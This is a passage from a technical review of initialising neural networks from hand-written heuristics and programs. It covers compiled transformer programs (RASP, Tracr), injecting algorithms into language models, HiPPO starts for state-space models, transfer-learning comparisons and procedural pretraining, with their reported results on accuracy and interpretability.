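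Even when unlearning works, it improves a network's performance more than people's understanding of it. As training replaces more of the heuristic, a designer can infer less about the network from having written that heuristic. The designer can still check whether the heuristic is limiting the network by training an ordinary network from random weights on the same examples. On the second MONKS problem, this comparison would have revealed the problem with the damaged rules, because the ordinary network learned the task and the network given those rules did not.

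## Programs built into transformers and language models

The damaged MONKS rules failed partly because they contained errors that small training steps could not repair. A designer who knows a correct algorithm for the task avoids that problem. Software can now write such an algorithm exactly into a transformer's weights, so researchers can check whether the network still runs it after training. They have also begun to add programs to language models that are already trained.

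### A programming language for transformers

A transformer treats a text as a row of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which at first describes only the token and its place in the row. Attention layers and feed-forward layers take turns adding to this list. For each position, an attention layer scores every position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted average of information from those positions. One attention layer can contain several such mechanisms, called heads. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In a language model, the final list determines the prediction of the next token.

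Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed the language RASP so that its operations match these layers. An elementwise operation, such as "is this token an x?", works on each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together move information between positions, like an attention head. "Select" compares all pairs of positions and marks those that pass a test, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. To reverse a word, for example, "select" marks for each position the one equally far from the other end, and "aggregate" fetches the letter there, so "hey" becomes "yeh".

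RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A compiler can therefore work out how large a transformer a RASP program needs. For example, a program that checks whether two kinds of brackets balance needs two layers and three heads. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system this way, since no one can write those as ordinary programs either.

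### A counting program as weights

Tracr's main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x. It has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions averaged | frac_prevs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
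| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |

The compiled network in *Tracr* has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two are is_x and frac_prevs. A feed-forward layer fills in is_x, and the attention layer after it fills in frac_prevs. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because Tracr's transformers always alternate attention and feed-forward layers, starting with attention.

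The attention layer has to average the selected positions equally and ignore the rest, so Tracr gives each selected position a score of 100 and each unselected one a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so if three positions are selected, each gets a third of the weight, and an unselected position gets about 10⁻⁴⁴. Every text begins with a special marker. In programs where "select" may select no positions, the marker can have a score of 50, so that it takes nearly all the weight when nothing is selected and almost none otherwise.

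For longer programs, Tracr builds a graph of the operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made block of weights and stacks the blocks in a workable order. Tracr usually represents a variable that has a few possible values with a separate number for each value, much as Cajal uses two numbers for true and false.

The resulting weights look different from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of them are zero and that no two variables share a direction in the residual stream. Trained networks are thought to represent more features than they have numbers to store them in, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Tracr instead reserves space for each variable in every layer, even where the program no longer uses it. It also leaves out normalisation, a step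 in most language models that rescales the residual stream before each layer. Normalisation would make a stored value of 1/3 depend on all the other numbers at that position.

Ordinary training does nothing to maintain the compiler's readable layout. A later compiler, *ALTA* (2024), relaxes one of RASP's limits by reusing the same weights in every layer and letting the number of layers depend on the input. Its programs still occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights, and ALTA has limited support for numerical calculations. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles another language, modelled on theories of human cognition, into transformers that write text one token at a time.

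### Compiled weights as a starting point

One reason to start from a program is that training from random weights may never find it. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) presents a RASP program for ReCOGS, a test in which a network translates simple English sentences into a formal record of who did what to whom. In the hardest part of the test, phrases such as "on the table" describe the subject of a sentence, although in the training examples they describe only objects. The program got 92.2 per cent of these sentences right, while transformers trained from random weights averaged 19.7 per cent.

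The program had a large advantage because Bruns supplied the parts of speech and designed its patterns around the grammar of the test. The result shows that training usually misses a much better solution. It does not show that training which started from that solution would keep it, because Bruns ran the program in an interpreter and did not train it.

Writing the program did help to predict the errors of the trained transformers, even though they had started from random weights. Bruns found that the program needed a rule to ignore nouns inside the added phrases. Without one, it could take "the cake on the table burned" to mean that the table burned. Bruns suspected that the trained transformers lacked an equivalent rule, and correctly predicted 96 per cent of one category of their errors.

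Theory has less to say about which programs a network will learn. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, observe that most work on transformers asks which programs their weights can express. For programs in a variant called C-RASP, they prove that a number of examples of order

L · d · log Q / ε

is enough for learning, where L is the number of layers, d the width of the network, Q the number of values each weight can take and ε the permitted error rate. But the proof assumes a learner that draws random weights again and again until a network fits every example, which would take far too long in practice. The bound concerns how many examples a learner needs, whereas a compiled start mainly addresses the difficulty of finding the right weights.

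Training can easily change the balance among the tokens that a compiled attention head already averages, but it receives almost no signal to include another one. If a position has attention weight a, the slope of that weight with respect to the position's score is a(1 − a). This slope is 0.22 for one of three equally selected positions, but about 10⁻⁴⁴ for an unselected one. KBANN's steep units have the same conflict between exact logic and usable gradients. This conflict may partly explain why the compiled counter that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned learned to count b's only at the higher learning rates.

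The *Tracr* paper includes a more restricted kind of training. The researchers froze all the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer numbers. They trained it both to produce correct answers and to match the original network after every layer. The counting program still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. With 8, the matrix kept is_x and frac_prevs mostly separate and discarded the inputs for a, b and c, which do not affect the answer.

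The result was less faithful for a sorting program. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compiled program stores each token's target position using a separate number for every possible position, while the compressed network seems to store it as the size of a single number. Someone reading the compressed network with the compiler's labels would misunderstand it, even though training had changed only one matrix and the loss had penalised departures from the original. A designer who wants to improve a heuristic would normally constrain training far less.

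One researcher constructed a network by hand, setting its weights by combining mechanisms found in trained networks with the researcher's own ideas. The network was then trained on a new task, a small version of IsarStep, which is a collection of mathematical proofs with missing steps. Its accuracy was 6.1 per cent higher than a randomly initialised network's when counting only its first answer, and 9.1 per cent higher when counting its ten best answers. It also reached most of a pretrained network's accuracy with 18 per cent of the modules. The researcher judged the result highly interpretable but called the experiments very preliminary.

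### Distilling a program into GPT-2

A language model already has useful weights, so a designer who wants it to run a particular algorithm cannot simply overwrite them. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained GPT-2-large to imitate the internal values of a compiled program while it kept its general abilities. This is imitation, not heuristic initialisation, but it copies the steps of the program as well as its answers. Their loss has three parts:

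loss = task error + mismatch with the program + change on ordinary text

They measured the mismatch by training a linear map from GPT-2's residual stream to the compiled program's, and comparing the map's output with the program's residual stream after each of the program's layers. The last part of the loss penalises the model for predicting ordinary web text differently from the original GPT-2.

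They also made it harder for the model to bypass the program. After the last matched layer, they kept the part of the residual stream that held the program's variables and replaced the rest with values from another training example, so any other solution the model had stored there would belong to the wrong problem.

They tried three programs. One checked whether three kinds of brackets balance, where different kinds may overlap, as in "[(])". Another counted x's, and the third added numbers of up to three digits. On familiar inputs, GPT-2 reached 99.9, 99.2 and 95.0 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent or less before training. Fine-tuning without the program scored higher, at 100, 99.8 and 99.7 per cent. Neither method noticeably changed the model's accuracy on a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage.

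The more informative results come from unfamiliar inputs. The compiled program would solve some of these perfectly but does not support others.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Compiled program solves them | GPT-2 with the program (%) | GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets, last one missing | yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Brackets, three times as long | no | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Brackets, a fourth kind | no | 99.1 | 84.3 |
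| Counting, only x's | yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting, every y replaced by z | yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Counting, three times as long | no | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Sums with a carry through every digit | yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Sums of four-digit numbers | no | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Sums with decimals | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The program made the model much more reliable with brackets but did not help with counting or addition. It was also a poor guide to the model's behaviour, since the two succeeded or failed together in only four of the nine rows. For example, the counting program ignores every letter except x, but replacing y with z reduced the model's accuracy from 99.2 to 4.6 per cent.

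Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably does not represent the program's variables on inputs very different from the training examples. They suggest that some programs may be inherently harder for transformers to learn, and that the restricted version of RASP in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) might explain why.

On familiar inputs, the linear map can recover the program's variables from GPT-2's residual stream, whose raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader. For "[(])", it produces a table of named variables that shows one opening and one closing bracket of each of the two kinds, none left over, and the answer "true".

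Finding a variable does not prove that the model uses it, so Vergara-Browne and Soto added random noise to the part of the residual stream that holds the answer. In the bracket task, this lowered accuracy much more than noise of the same size in other directions, which is strong evidence that the model uses the stored answer. The test is weaker evidence about the program's intermediate steps, because they added the noise only after the last matched layer. The model could have computed the answer in some other way and still stored it in the expected place.

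### Arithmetic written into the weights

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added a program to existing language models without training. Software calculated the weights for an arithmetic circuit from formulas and wrote them into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, which have between three and five billion weights. The circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers of up to six digits, but accepts a multiplication only if the product has at most seven digits. Its non-zero weights make up less than 0.06 per cent of either model.

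The circuit has its own space in the residual stream. Each model uses 2,560 numbers at every position, and Sah added 1,140 for Granite and 2,555 for Qwen. The extra space changes the effect of normalisation, which divides every number by their typical size. If d numbers are in use and a designer adds K empty ones, the typical size falls and the original numbers come out too large by a factor of

√((d + K) / d)

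which is 1.20 for Granite and 1.41 for Qwen. Sah multiplied the original numbers by the inverse factor to correct for this. Without the correction, accuracy on a set of school science questions fell by 19 points for Granite and 54 for Qwen.

Normalisation also rescales the circuit's own numbers, by a factor λ that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah dealt with this by storing a reference value r next to each value x. Since normalisation multiplies both by λ, their ratio stays the same. The layers of these models cannot divide directly, but they contain the function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), for which

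(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) · (−eᵘx) du = x/r

when the integral runs over all values of u. A row of units, one for each of a few dozen evenly spaced values of u, adds up to almost exactly this integral. When Sah used units of a single scale instead, accuracy fell to 8.3 per cent for Granite and 20.0 per cent for Qwen.

Because the weights come from formulas, Sah could calculate how large the circuit's errors could get before running it. A carry comes out wrong only if the accumulated rounding error reaches 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic this error stays below 0.15, so every carry is exact. In the less precise 16-bit format that language models often use, the worst case is above 0.5, so exact carries are not guaranteed. Granite scored 99.17 per cent on 1,200 problems in the 16-bit format and 100 per cent in the 32-bit format. Qwen scored 100 per cent in both.

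These scores cover the digits that the circuit writes. In a direct comparison with fine-tuning, Granite scored 96.7 per cent with the circuit and 42.2 per cent after training on 12,800 arithmetic examples. Qwen scored 99.7 per cent with the circuit and 61.7 per cent after the training. The fine-tuning was a weak baseline, though, because it lasted only 400 steps and left Qwen worse at these problems than the untouched model, which scored 73.7 per cent.

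The circuit was also predictable on text outside the scope of the built-in circuits, including decimals, long chains of sums and numbers with seven or more digits. It stayed off in all 11,134 tests with such text. Both models did about as well as before on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Across eight ways of writing an arithmetic problem, accuracy was 94.07 per cent for Granite and 96.60 per cent for Qwen, so recognising a problem is apparently less reliable than solving it.

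An exact circuit can still have unexpected effects on the rest of a model. Granite normally represents up to three digits as one token, but an early version of the circuit wrote each digit as a separate token. The circuit's arithmetic was almost always right, yet Granite's score on a sample of school maths problems fell from 68.3 to 36.7 per cent. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite had previously solved but now got wrong, the circuit calculated correctly, but the learned part of the model then misinterpreted the digits or continued badly from them. The final version groups digits as Granite normally does, which removed the problem.

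No one trained the circuit after Sah wrote it, so its formulas still describe it exactly. Its predictability therefore does not show that a hand-written circuit would remain understandable after training. Fine-tuning the whole model could change the circuit's weights.

### Training that tests the program

A designer can also include the program in the loss, so that training keeps rewarding the network for following it. In an early form of this, Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that counts, for each token in a text, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. They then trained a transformer on both the correct answers and the program's attention patterns. The transformer was 99.9 per cent accurate, and its attention closely resembled the program's. But attention patterns show only where a network gets its information, and the feed-forward layers could still process that information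 differently from the program.

Interchange intervention training tests the computation more directly. The designer assigns each variable in the program to a part of the network. Suppose a program counts the x's in a text and then reports whether the count is even or odd. The count is 2 for "x x y" and 1 for "x y y". During training, the procedure runs the network on the first text, but in the part that should hold the count, it substitutes the value from the second text. With a count of 1, the program would answer "odd", so the loss penalises the network if it answers differently.

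Gupta and colleagues found that this method never tests the parts of the network that have no assigned variable, so those parts can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the designer assigns this calculation to unit A and nothing to units B and C. If A outputs 3x + 2, B outputs x and C outputs −x, their sum is correct for every x. Replacing A's value with one from another run also gives the expected result. But if x = 1 and B's value is replaced with one from a run where x = 5, the output changes from 5 to 9.

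Their strict version also replaces the values of unassigned parts and penalises any resulting change in the answer. In their tests, unassigned parts strongly affected the output of networks trained with the original method, but had little effect in networks trained with the strict version. The same problem can arise in a network that starts from a heuristic. Even if every named unit keeps its meaning, the added weights may compute part of the answer, so a person who checks only the named units can misunderstand the network.

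Gupta and colleagues used the strict method to build 86 small transformers with known algorithms, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and their algorithms seem harder to find than those in Tracr's own networks. So a network can implement a known program without having readable weights. But the guarantee holds only for familiar inputs. The answers changed when the researchers set unassigned parts to zero, which never happened in training.

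Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the technique to show that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to its algorithm. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They trained 100 varied networks for each program. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers hardly distinguish them, but comparing their internal values did. The average score was 0.43 between sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, where 1 means that two programs are indistinguishable by this comparison. A designer could compare a network before and after training in the same way, without first working out what the trained network computes.

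The networks in this collection did not start from compiled weights. Most have more attention heads than the Tracr versions and a different internal size, so the compiled weights would not fit. The networks follow the programs because the loss tested every assigned part until training ended. Heuristic initialisation only determines which algorithm the network runs at first. After that, an ordinary loss rewards correct answers however the network reaches them.

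A designer could combine the two by starting from a heuristic and testing its variables throughout training. But the strict method takes its correct answers from the program itself, so a network that passes every test can only reproduce the program, including its mistakes. To improve on a heuristic, the designer would have to take the correct answers from data and test only the variables that should keep their meaning. The rest of the network could change freely and would be no easier to understand than any other trained network.

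## How far the comparison with transfer learning holds

In their discussion, Rajagopal and colleagues write that their method "can be thought of as transfer learning", with the weights and architecture taken from a heuristic. Ordinary transfer learning takes them from a network already trained on another task. For example, an engineer with few chest X-rays may start from a network trained to classify everyday photographs. In both cases, gradient descent begins from weights that already do something useful. Researchers have studied transfer learning much more closely than heuristic initialisation, so if the comparison holds, some of their results and experimental controls should carry over.

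### Borrowing from a network or from a person

The knowledge in a transferred network comes from training examples, usually a great many, while a heuristic needs none beyond what its designer has seen. A heuristic is also normally designed for the task at hand, and the digit heuristic recognised digits before any training. A network transferred from photographs to X-rays usually gets a new last layer with random weights, because its old one was trained to recognise cats and cars rather than diseases. Its first answers are little better than guesses, so this common form of transfer learning has no counterpart to the "known performance threshold".

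The designer of a heuristic can say what each unit computes before training starts, but an engineer who starts from a network trained on photographs has to find out by examining it. This is easiest for the first layer. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) notes that many networks trained on natural images learn similar first-layer filters, which respond to stripes at particular angles and to blobs of colour.

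These first filters suit many image tasks, whereas the last layers suit mainly the task the network was trained on. But Yosinski and colleagues found that transferring almost any number of layers could improve results on new examples, and that the benefit lasted through fine-tuning. Heuristics vary just as much in how widely they apply. The Chou-Fasman rules apply only to proteins, while Newton's method works on a wide range of equations. A designer can usually tell how widely a heuristic applies by reading it, whereas an engineer has to test how widely a network's features transfer.

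A badly matched source can do harm in both cases. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) fine-tuned Pythia, a small language model, on Long Range Arena, a set of tests with very long inputs, such as nested lists, texts and images read pixel by pixel. Pythia averaged 71.6 per cent on the five tests for which it has a score, compared with 62.8 for the same architecture trained from random weights. A transformer of a different design, also trained from random weights, averaged 72.2. Pythia scored higher than this transformer on text (83.4 to 79.1) but lower on images (67.4 to 75.0).

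A poor match made Pythia less accurate, but it still did better than its randomly initialised copy. The damaged MONKS rules did worse, probably in part because a network translated from a few rules has few spare units, while a transferred network normally has many.

### What fine-tuning keeps

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) examined image networks before and after fine-tuning on chest X-rays. It measured how similar the values computed by two networks were at the same depth, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent).

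| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two networks from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning preserved much of what the early layers computed but almost nothing of what the last block computed. Yet the two fine-tuned copies resembled each other more than either resembled the starting network, so training had changed them in similar ways. They also made many of the same mistakes. Networks trained from random weights had much less in common, even when they were accurate.

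If networks trained from the same heuristic also end up alike, someone who has worked out one could reuse much of that work on the others. But the transfer learning result depends on how close the tasks are. When the new task used ordinary photographs, the weights ended 165 units from where they started, while two randomly initialised networks ended 815 units apart. For the X-rays, the corresponding distances were 237 and 255.

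*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that transferred weights tend to stay near their starting values, particularly where transfer helps most. With more data, the earlier layers adapt too. This agrees with the earlier evidence on weight drift, and it is a problem for anyone who wants both a readable network and a large improvement.

Pictures of what units respond to give a more mixed impression. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) examines a network trained on general photographs and then fine-tuned on celebrity faces. Face detectors appeared early in fine-tuning, mostly in units that had shown nothing similar before, although some developed directly from older detectors. Units tended to keep responding to patterns of the same size, but evidently what those patterns depict can change, and a label from before the further training would then be misleading.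 These measurements do not test how well a person can explain or predict the network's behaviour, but they could show whether the units of a translated heuristic had changed.

### Features, statistics and the size of the weights

Good starting weights can help a network for reasons that have little to do with what they encode. To separate these reasons from the effect of the encoded content, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the images of the new task into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks leave pieces of an object intact. Shuffling blocks of one pixel destroys every shape, so an edge detector learned from photographs is no longer useful, but the image still contains the same pixel values.

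On photographs and clip art, the transferred network's advantage in accuracy shrank as the shuffled blocks got smaller, as one would expect if it had been reusing visual features. On simple line drawings, the advantage did not shrink. The advantage in training speed did not depend on recognisable shapes. Randomly initialised networks trained much more slowly on badly shuffled images, while transferred ones trained at a fairly steady rate. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data, which shuffling does not disturb.

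Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, scrambled the weights instead of the images. They first trained a transformer with 60 million weights on an artificial task called Set, in which the model copies a list without its repeats, so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". They then fine-tuned it on six real tasks, including summarising news and translating program code. On average, training on Set first closed 65 per cent of the performance gap between starting from random weights and starting from weights trained on web text.

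Next they kept only the mean and spread of the values in each trained weight matrix and drew new random weights to match. This start still closed 39 per cent of the gap. On one task, turning requests into formal commands, accuracy was 38.6 per cent from ordinary random weights, 66.6 from the matched random weights, 71.7 from the Set network and 81.0 from the network trained on text. On that task, the matched random weights, which had no learned structure, gave about 85 per cent of the Set network's improvement over ordinary random weights.

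Lowering a single constant that scales the values entering every attention layer closed 21 per cent of the gap on average. Matching only the overall spread of the network's weights was unreliable and sometimes did worse than the usual random start. The relative sizes of the weights in different matrices evidently matter more than one common scale.

### The scrambled control

If a network trains better from a heuristic's weights than from random ones, part of the gain may come from the size of the weights rather than from the heuristic itself. Comparing the two starts in the same architecture, as Silva and Gombolay did, does not rule this out unless the random weights have the same scale as the heuristic's. An experiment on heuristic initialisation therefore needs a third start, made by shuffling the entries within each of the heuristic's weight matrices, so that the network keeps the same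 weight values but no longer carries out the heuristic.

For the distance formula with two measurements, shuffling could turn the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), into one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). d² would then be twice the product of the two differences, so if one person is 1 unit taller than another but has arms 1 unit shorter, the "squared distance" between them is −2. If a network trained from this matrix did as well as one trained from the identity, the idea of distance would have contributed nothing to the result.

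The random matrix in the blurring task of Velez-Ginorio and colleagues served as a similar control. But shuffling weights can do too much damage. A KBANN unit with a threshold of 6 might end up with no positive weights, so it would stay off for every example and hardly train. The heuristic would then look good only because the control was broken. Scrambling the weights in stages is safer, for example by first exchanging them only among units with similar functions.

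Claims about understanding need the same control. Towell and Shavlik's method for extracting rules works well when weights fall into a few groups. Shuffled KBANN weights would start in the same groups as the originals, so a network trained from them might also produce short rules, though probably not rules with familiar names. Comparing the two sets of rules would show how much of the readability came from the biologists' knowledge and how much came from starting with grouped weights.

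### A memory derived by hand

State-space models are a case where hand-derived starting weights made a very large difference. Such a model reads a long sequence while keeping a state x, a list of N numbers that has to summarise everything so far. If u is the input and y the output,

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu, and y = Cx

The matrix A determines what the state remembers. In *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) introduced a model called S4, which starts A from a HiPPO matrix. HiPPO is a mathematical theory of how to compress the past of a signal into a few numbers. Counting rows n and columns k from zero, the entries are

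- −√((2n + 1)(2k + 1)) below the diagonal
- −(n + 1) on the diagonal
- 0 above the diagonal

For a state of three numbers, the rows are (−1, 0, 0), (−1.73, −2, 0) and (−2.24, −3.87, −3). The first number in the state is then a fading average, in which an input from one unit of time ago counts 37 per cent as much as a current one. The other two add detail about how the signal has changed.

This is only partly heuristic initialisation. A person chose what A does, and training can change A, but the rest of the network starts at random, so the untrained model cannot usefully perform the task. Even so, Gu and colleagues report that replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix in an earlier model raised accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time.

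In the S4 paper's tests on small colour photographs, every start reached perfect accuracy on the training images when the matrix A was trainable, but accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points. The HiPPO start therefore helped mainly by leading to a solution that worked better on new images. S4 also requires A to have a special algebraic form that makes the model fast to compute. Random matrices of that form did poorly, so the form alone does not explain the gain.

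Deriving the weights by hand also did not mean that people understood the model. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains that the theory had produced S4's starting matrix for a system whose rule changes over time. S4 used the matrix in a system with a fixed rule, where it had no known mathematical meaning. S4's designers could write the starting weights in one line and had good evidence that they worked, but could not say why. The 2022 paper explained why: the state describes the past as a sum of standard curves, called Legendre polynomials, on an exponentially stretched time axis.

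*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) altered the HiPPO initialisation to varying degrees. Each part of the state has a fading rate and an oscillation frequency. One version kept all the rates and frequencies but paired them at random. Others randomised the fading rates, added noise or spaced the frequencies evenly. The study measured accuracy and how well the units' peaks of activity covered the delay after an event, as those of "time cells" do in the brain.

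HiPPO had neither the highest accuracy nor the best coverage, but its results varied least. A simpler set of starting weights that only approximates HiPPO's rates and frequencies performed almost the same, with coverage of 0.437 against HiPPO's 0.452 and accuracy of 88.7 per cent against HiPPO's 88.1. The benefit seems to come from an organised range of time scales rather than the exact formula. Coverage describes the model's inner workings, which most studies of starting weights do not measure, but it does not show whether a person can predict what the model will do.

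### Learning the start from the task's own data

Amos and colleagues asked whether such hand-derived starts are necessary. They used self-pretraining, in which a network first learns to fill in hidden parts of the task's own training inputs, or to predict what comes next, and only then learns the answers. This requires no extra data. On six of the Long Range Arena tests, average accuracy was:

| Model | Without self-pretraining (%) | With self-pretraining (%) |
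| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| S4, from HiPPO | 86.1 | 86.8 |

The gap fell from almost 12 points to about half a point. A much simpler relative of S4 also caught up. Self-pretraining raised its average on the four hardest types of test from 77 per cent to 83.4, slightly above the 82.8 that S4 averaged without self-pretraining. The gains remained when both kinds of training used the same amount of computation.

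HiPPO remained somewhat useful, since S4 kept a small lead after both models had pretrained. On an even longer test, with 65,536 pixels per image, self-pretraining also raised S4's accuracy from 67.8 to 87.1 per cent. But most of what HiPPO had supplied on these tests could be learned from the data. A heuristic that contains facts about the task, such as the biologists' rules, may be harder to replace in this way, particularly when there are few examples.

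The learned starts were in some respects more informative than the derived one. Amos and colleagues plotted how strongly each model's output depended on inputs a given number of steps back. With HiPPO, this influence fades at a fixed rate, whatever the task. After self-pretraining on text, the influence was more local. On images 128 pixels wide, it peaked at multiples of 128 steps, which correspond to the pixels directly above when a model reads an image row by row. A person can recognise that pattern at once, although nobody put it there. Amos and colleagues did not test whether the plots help anyone predict the model's answers, and their main results are about accuracy.

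### Formulas copied from trained transformers

Another approach is to look for a pattern in trained weights and write it into a new network by hand. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, found two such patterns in transformers trained on images. In each attention layer, one pair of weight matrices determines how much attention one part of the image pays to another. The product of this pair often resembled the identity matrix. A second pair determines what information the layer passes on, and its product resembled the negative of the identity. They started new networks with

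first product ≈ 0.7 Z + 0.7 I
second product ≈ 0.4 Z′ − 0.4 I

where I is the identity and Z and Z′ are random matrices. The first formula makes each patch of the image attend mostly to itself and, because the network's codes for neighbouring positions are similar, to the patches around it. The second subtracts some of what the patch finds there. Ignoring the random part, a patch with value 1 comes out as 0.6 in a uniform area and as 0.8 where the local average is 0.5. Patches that differ from their surroundings therefore stand out, much as they do after edge detection. Trockman and Kolter offer this as a possible explanation, not an established one.

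When a network classified small photographs into ten classes, starting from the formulas raised its accuracy from 86.7 to 91.4 per cent. Copying the attention weights and position codes from a trained network gave 91.2 per cent, so a few constants did as well as the learned numbers they summarised. Reversing the minus sign in the second formula reduced accuracy to 89.7 per cent. This test complements the scrambled control because it changes only one named feature of the initialisation.

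The formulas are easy to read, but they apply less widely than the results on photographs suggest. A trained language model showed different patterns, often with the opposite signs, and the gains on language were small. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends the idea to feed-forward layers. Trockman and Kolter measured accuracy and displayed the attention patterns before and after training. They call the formulas "interpretable", but this describes the initial weights, not the trained network.

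### Training first on simple programs

A designer can also train a network on a program's output instead of writing the program into its weights. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained transformers first on meaningless text, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists and lists without repeats, and then on the real task. Pretraining on brackets raised a small transformer's accuracy from 10 to 98 per cent on a test of recalling one item from a long list. The network has to look back for the opening bracket to place the closing one correctly, and this may be the skill that carried over.

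The method also helped language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Adding 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of such artificial text at the start of training improved on ordinary training. Models then reached the same loss with 55 per cent of the usual data for natural language, 67 per cent for code and 86 per cent for informal mathematics. Wu and colleagues found no such saving in 2022. In their experiments, a short period of training on Wikipedia helped more than longer training on artificial tasks. But they used the artificial tasks in place of ordinary text, not as a brief preparation for it.

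When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the artificial sequences, the benefit disappeared, and when they shuffled the learned weights within each layer, accuracy dropped sharply. An earlier study by part of the same team, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), found that the effect of scrambling depends on the task. The advantage disappeared for recall and addition but partly remained for sorting and language modelling. No single experiment can therefore settle how much of the benefit of a good starting point comes from structure.

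The 2025 study also shows that transferring all of a source model's weights can hide the benefit of transferring some of them. A transformer first trained on plain copying reached only 18.8 per cent on recall when fine-tuned with all its transferred weights, but 99.0 per cent when only the attention layers were transferred and everything else was reset to random values. The feed-forward layers had apparently learned something specific to copying that interfered with recall. An engineer can discover this only by trying different combinations of layers. Someone who designs a heuristic can at least inspect the suspect rule, though training may have changed it.

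Some combinations used layers from different networks. One joined attention layers from a network trained to remove repeats to feed-forward layers from a network trained on a cellular automaton (a row of cells that change by a fixed rule). This combination did fairly well on all four tests of recall, arithmetic and sorting, while each source by itself did badly on at least one.

In all this work, people know which program produced the data, but not how the network carries it out. The researchers located the useful structure in particular layers without reading an algorithm from it. They measured accuracy, loss and the amount of data, but didn't test whether the networks were easier to understand. Shinnick and colleagues call it wasteful to turn a simple rule into millions of examples, and ask whether the resulting structure could be written directly into the initial weights. Tracr can already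 write the rule itself into weights, but these tidy weights may not have the properties that made the learned weights a good starting point.

### A small network inside a larger one

One informal experiment did aim at interpretability. A researcher trained a small network on Domineering, a game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. The network had to judge positions and also predict, for each of 16 sectors of the board, how many more vertical than horizontal moves were available. The researcher then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one. All the new units in those layers started with outputs of zero, so the copied part initially computed the same values as before, just as added weights leave a heuristic unchanged.

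The larger network trained only on the game, with no reward for keeping track of the sectors. After training, a linear formula fitted to the values in its third layer explained about 33 per cent of the variation in the sector counts, compared with 28 per cent in large networks that had started at random. As a good control, the researcher also embedded a small network trained on the game without the sector task in a large network. The counts were then harder to recover than in large networks that had started at random, so the difference did not come simply from starting with trained weights.

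Both embedded versions learned the game faster, but the evidence for readability is weak. There were only three runs of each kind, and the difference between 33 and 28 per cent was still shrinking when training ended. Under one plausible curve fitted to the results, the difference would vanish, and under another, a small part would remain. The researcher also did not test whether the network used the counts. A translated heuristic would allow a stricter version of this test, because its designer knows what each original unit should compute and could follow it through training.
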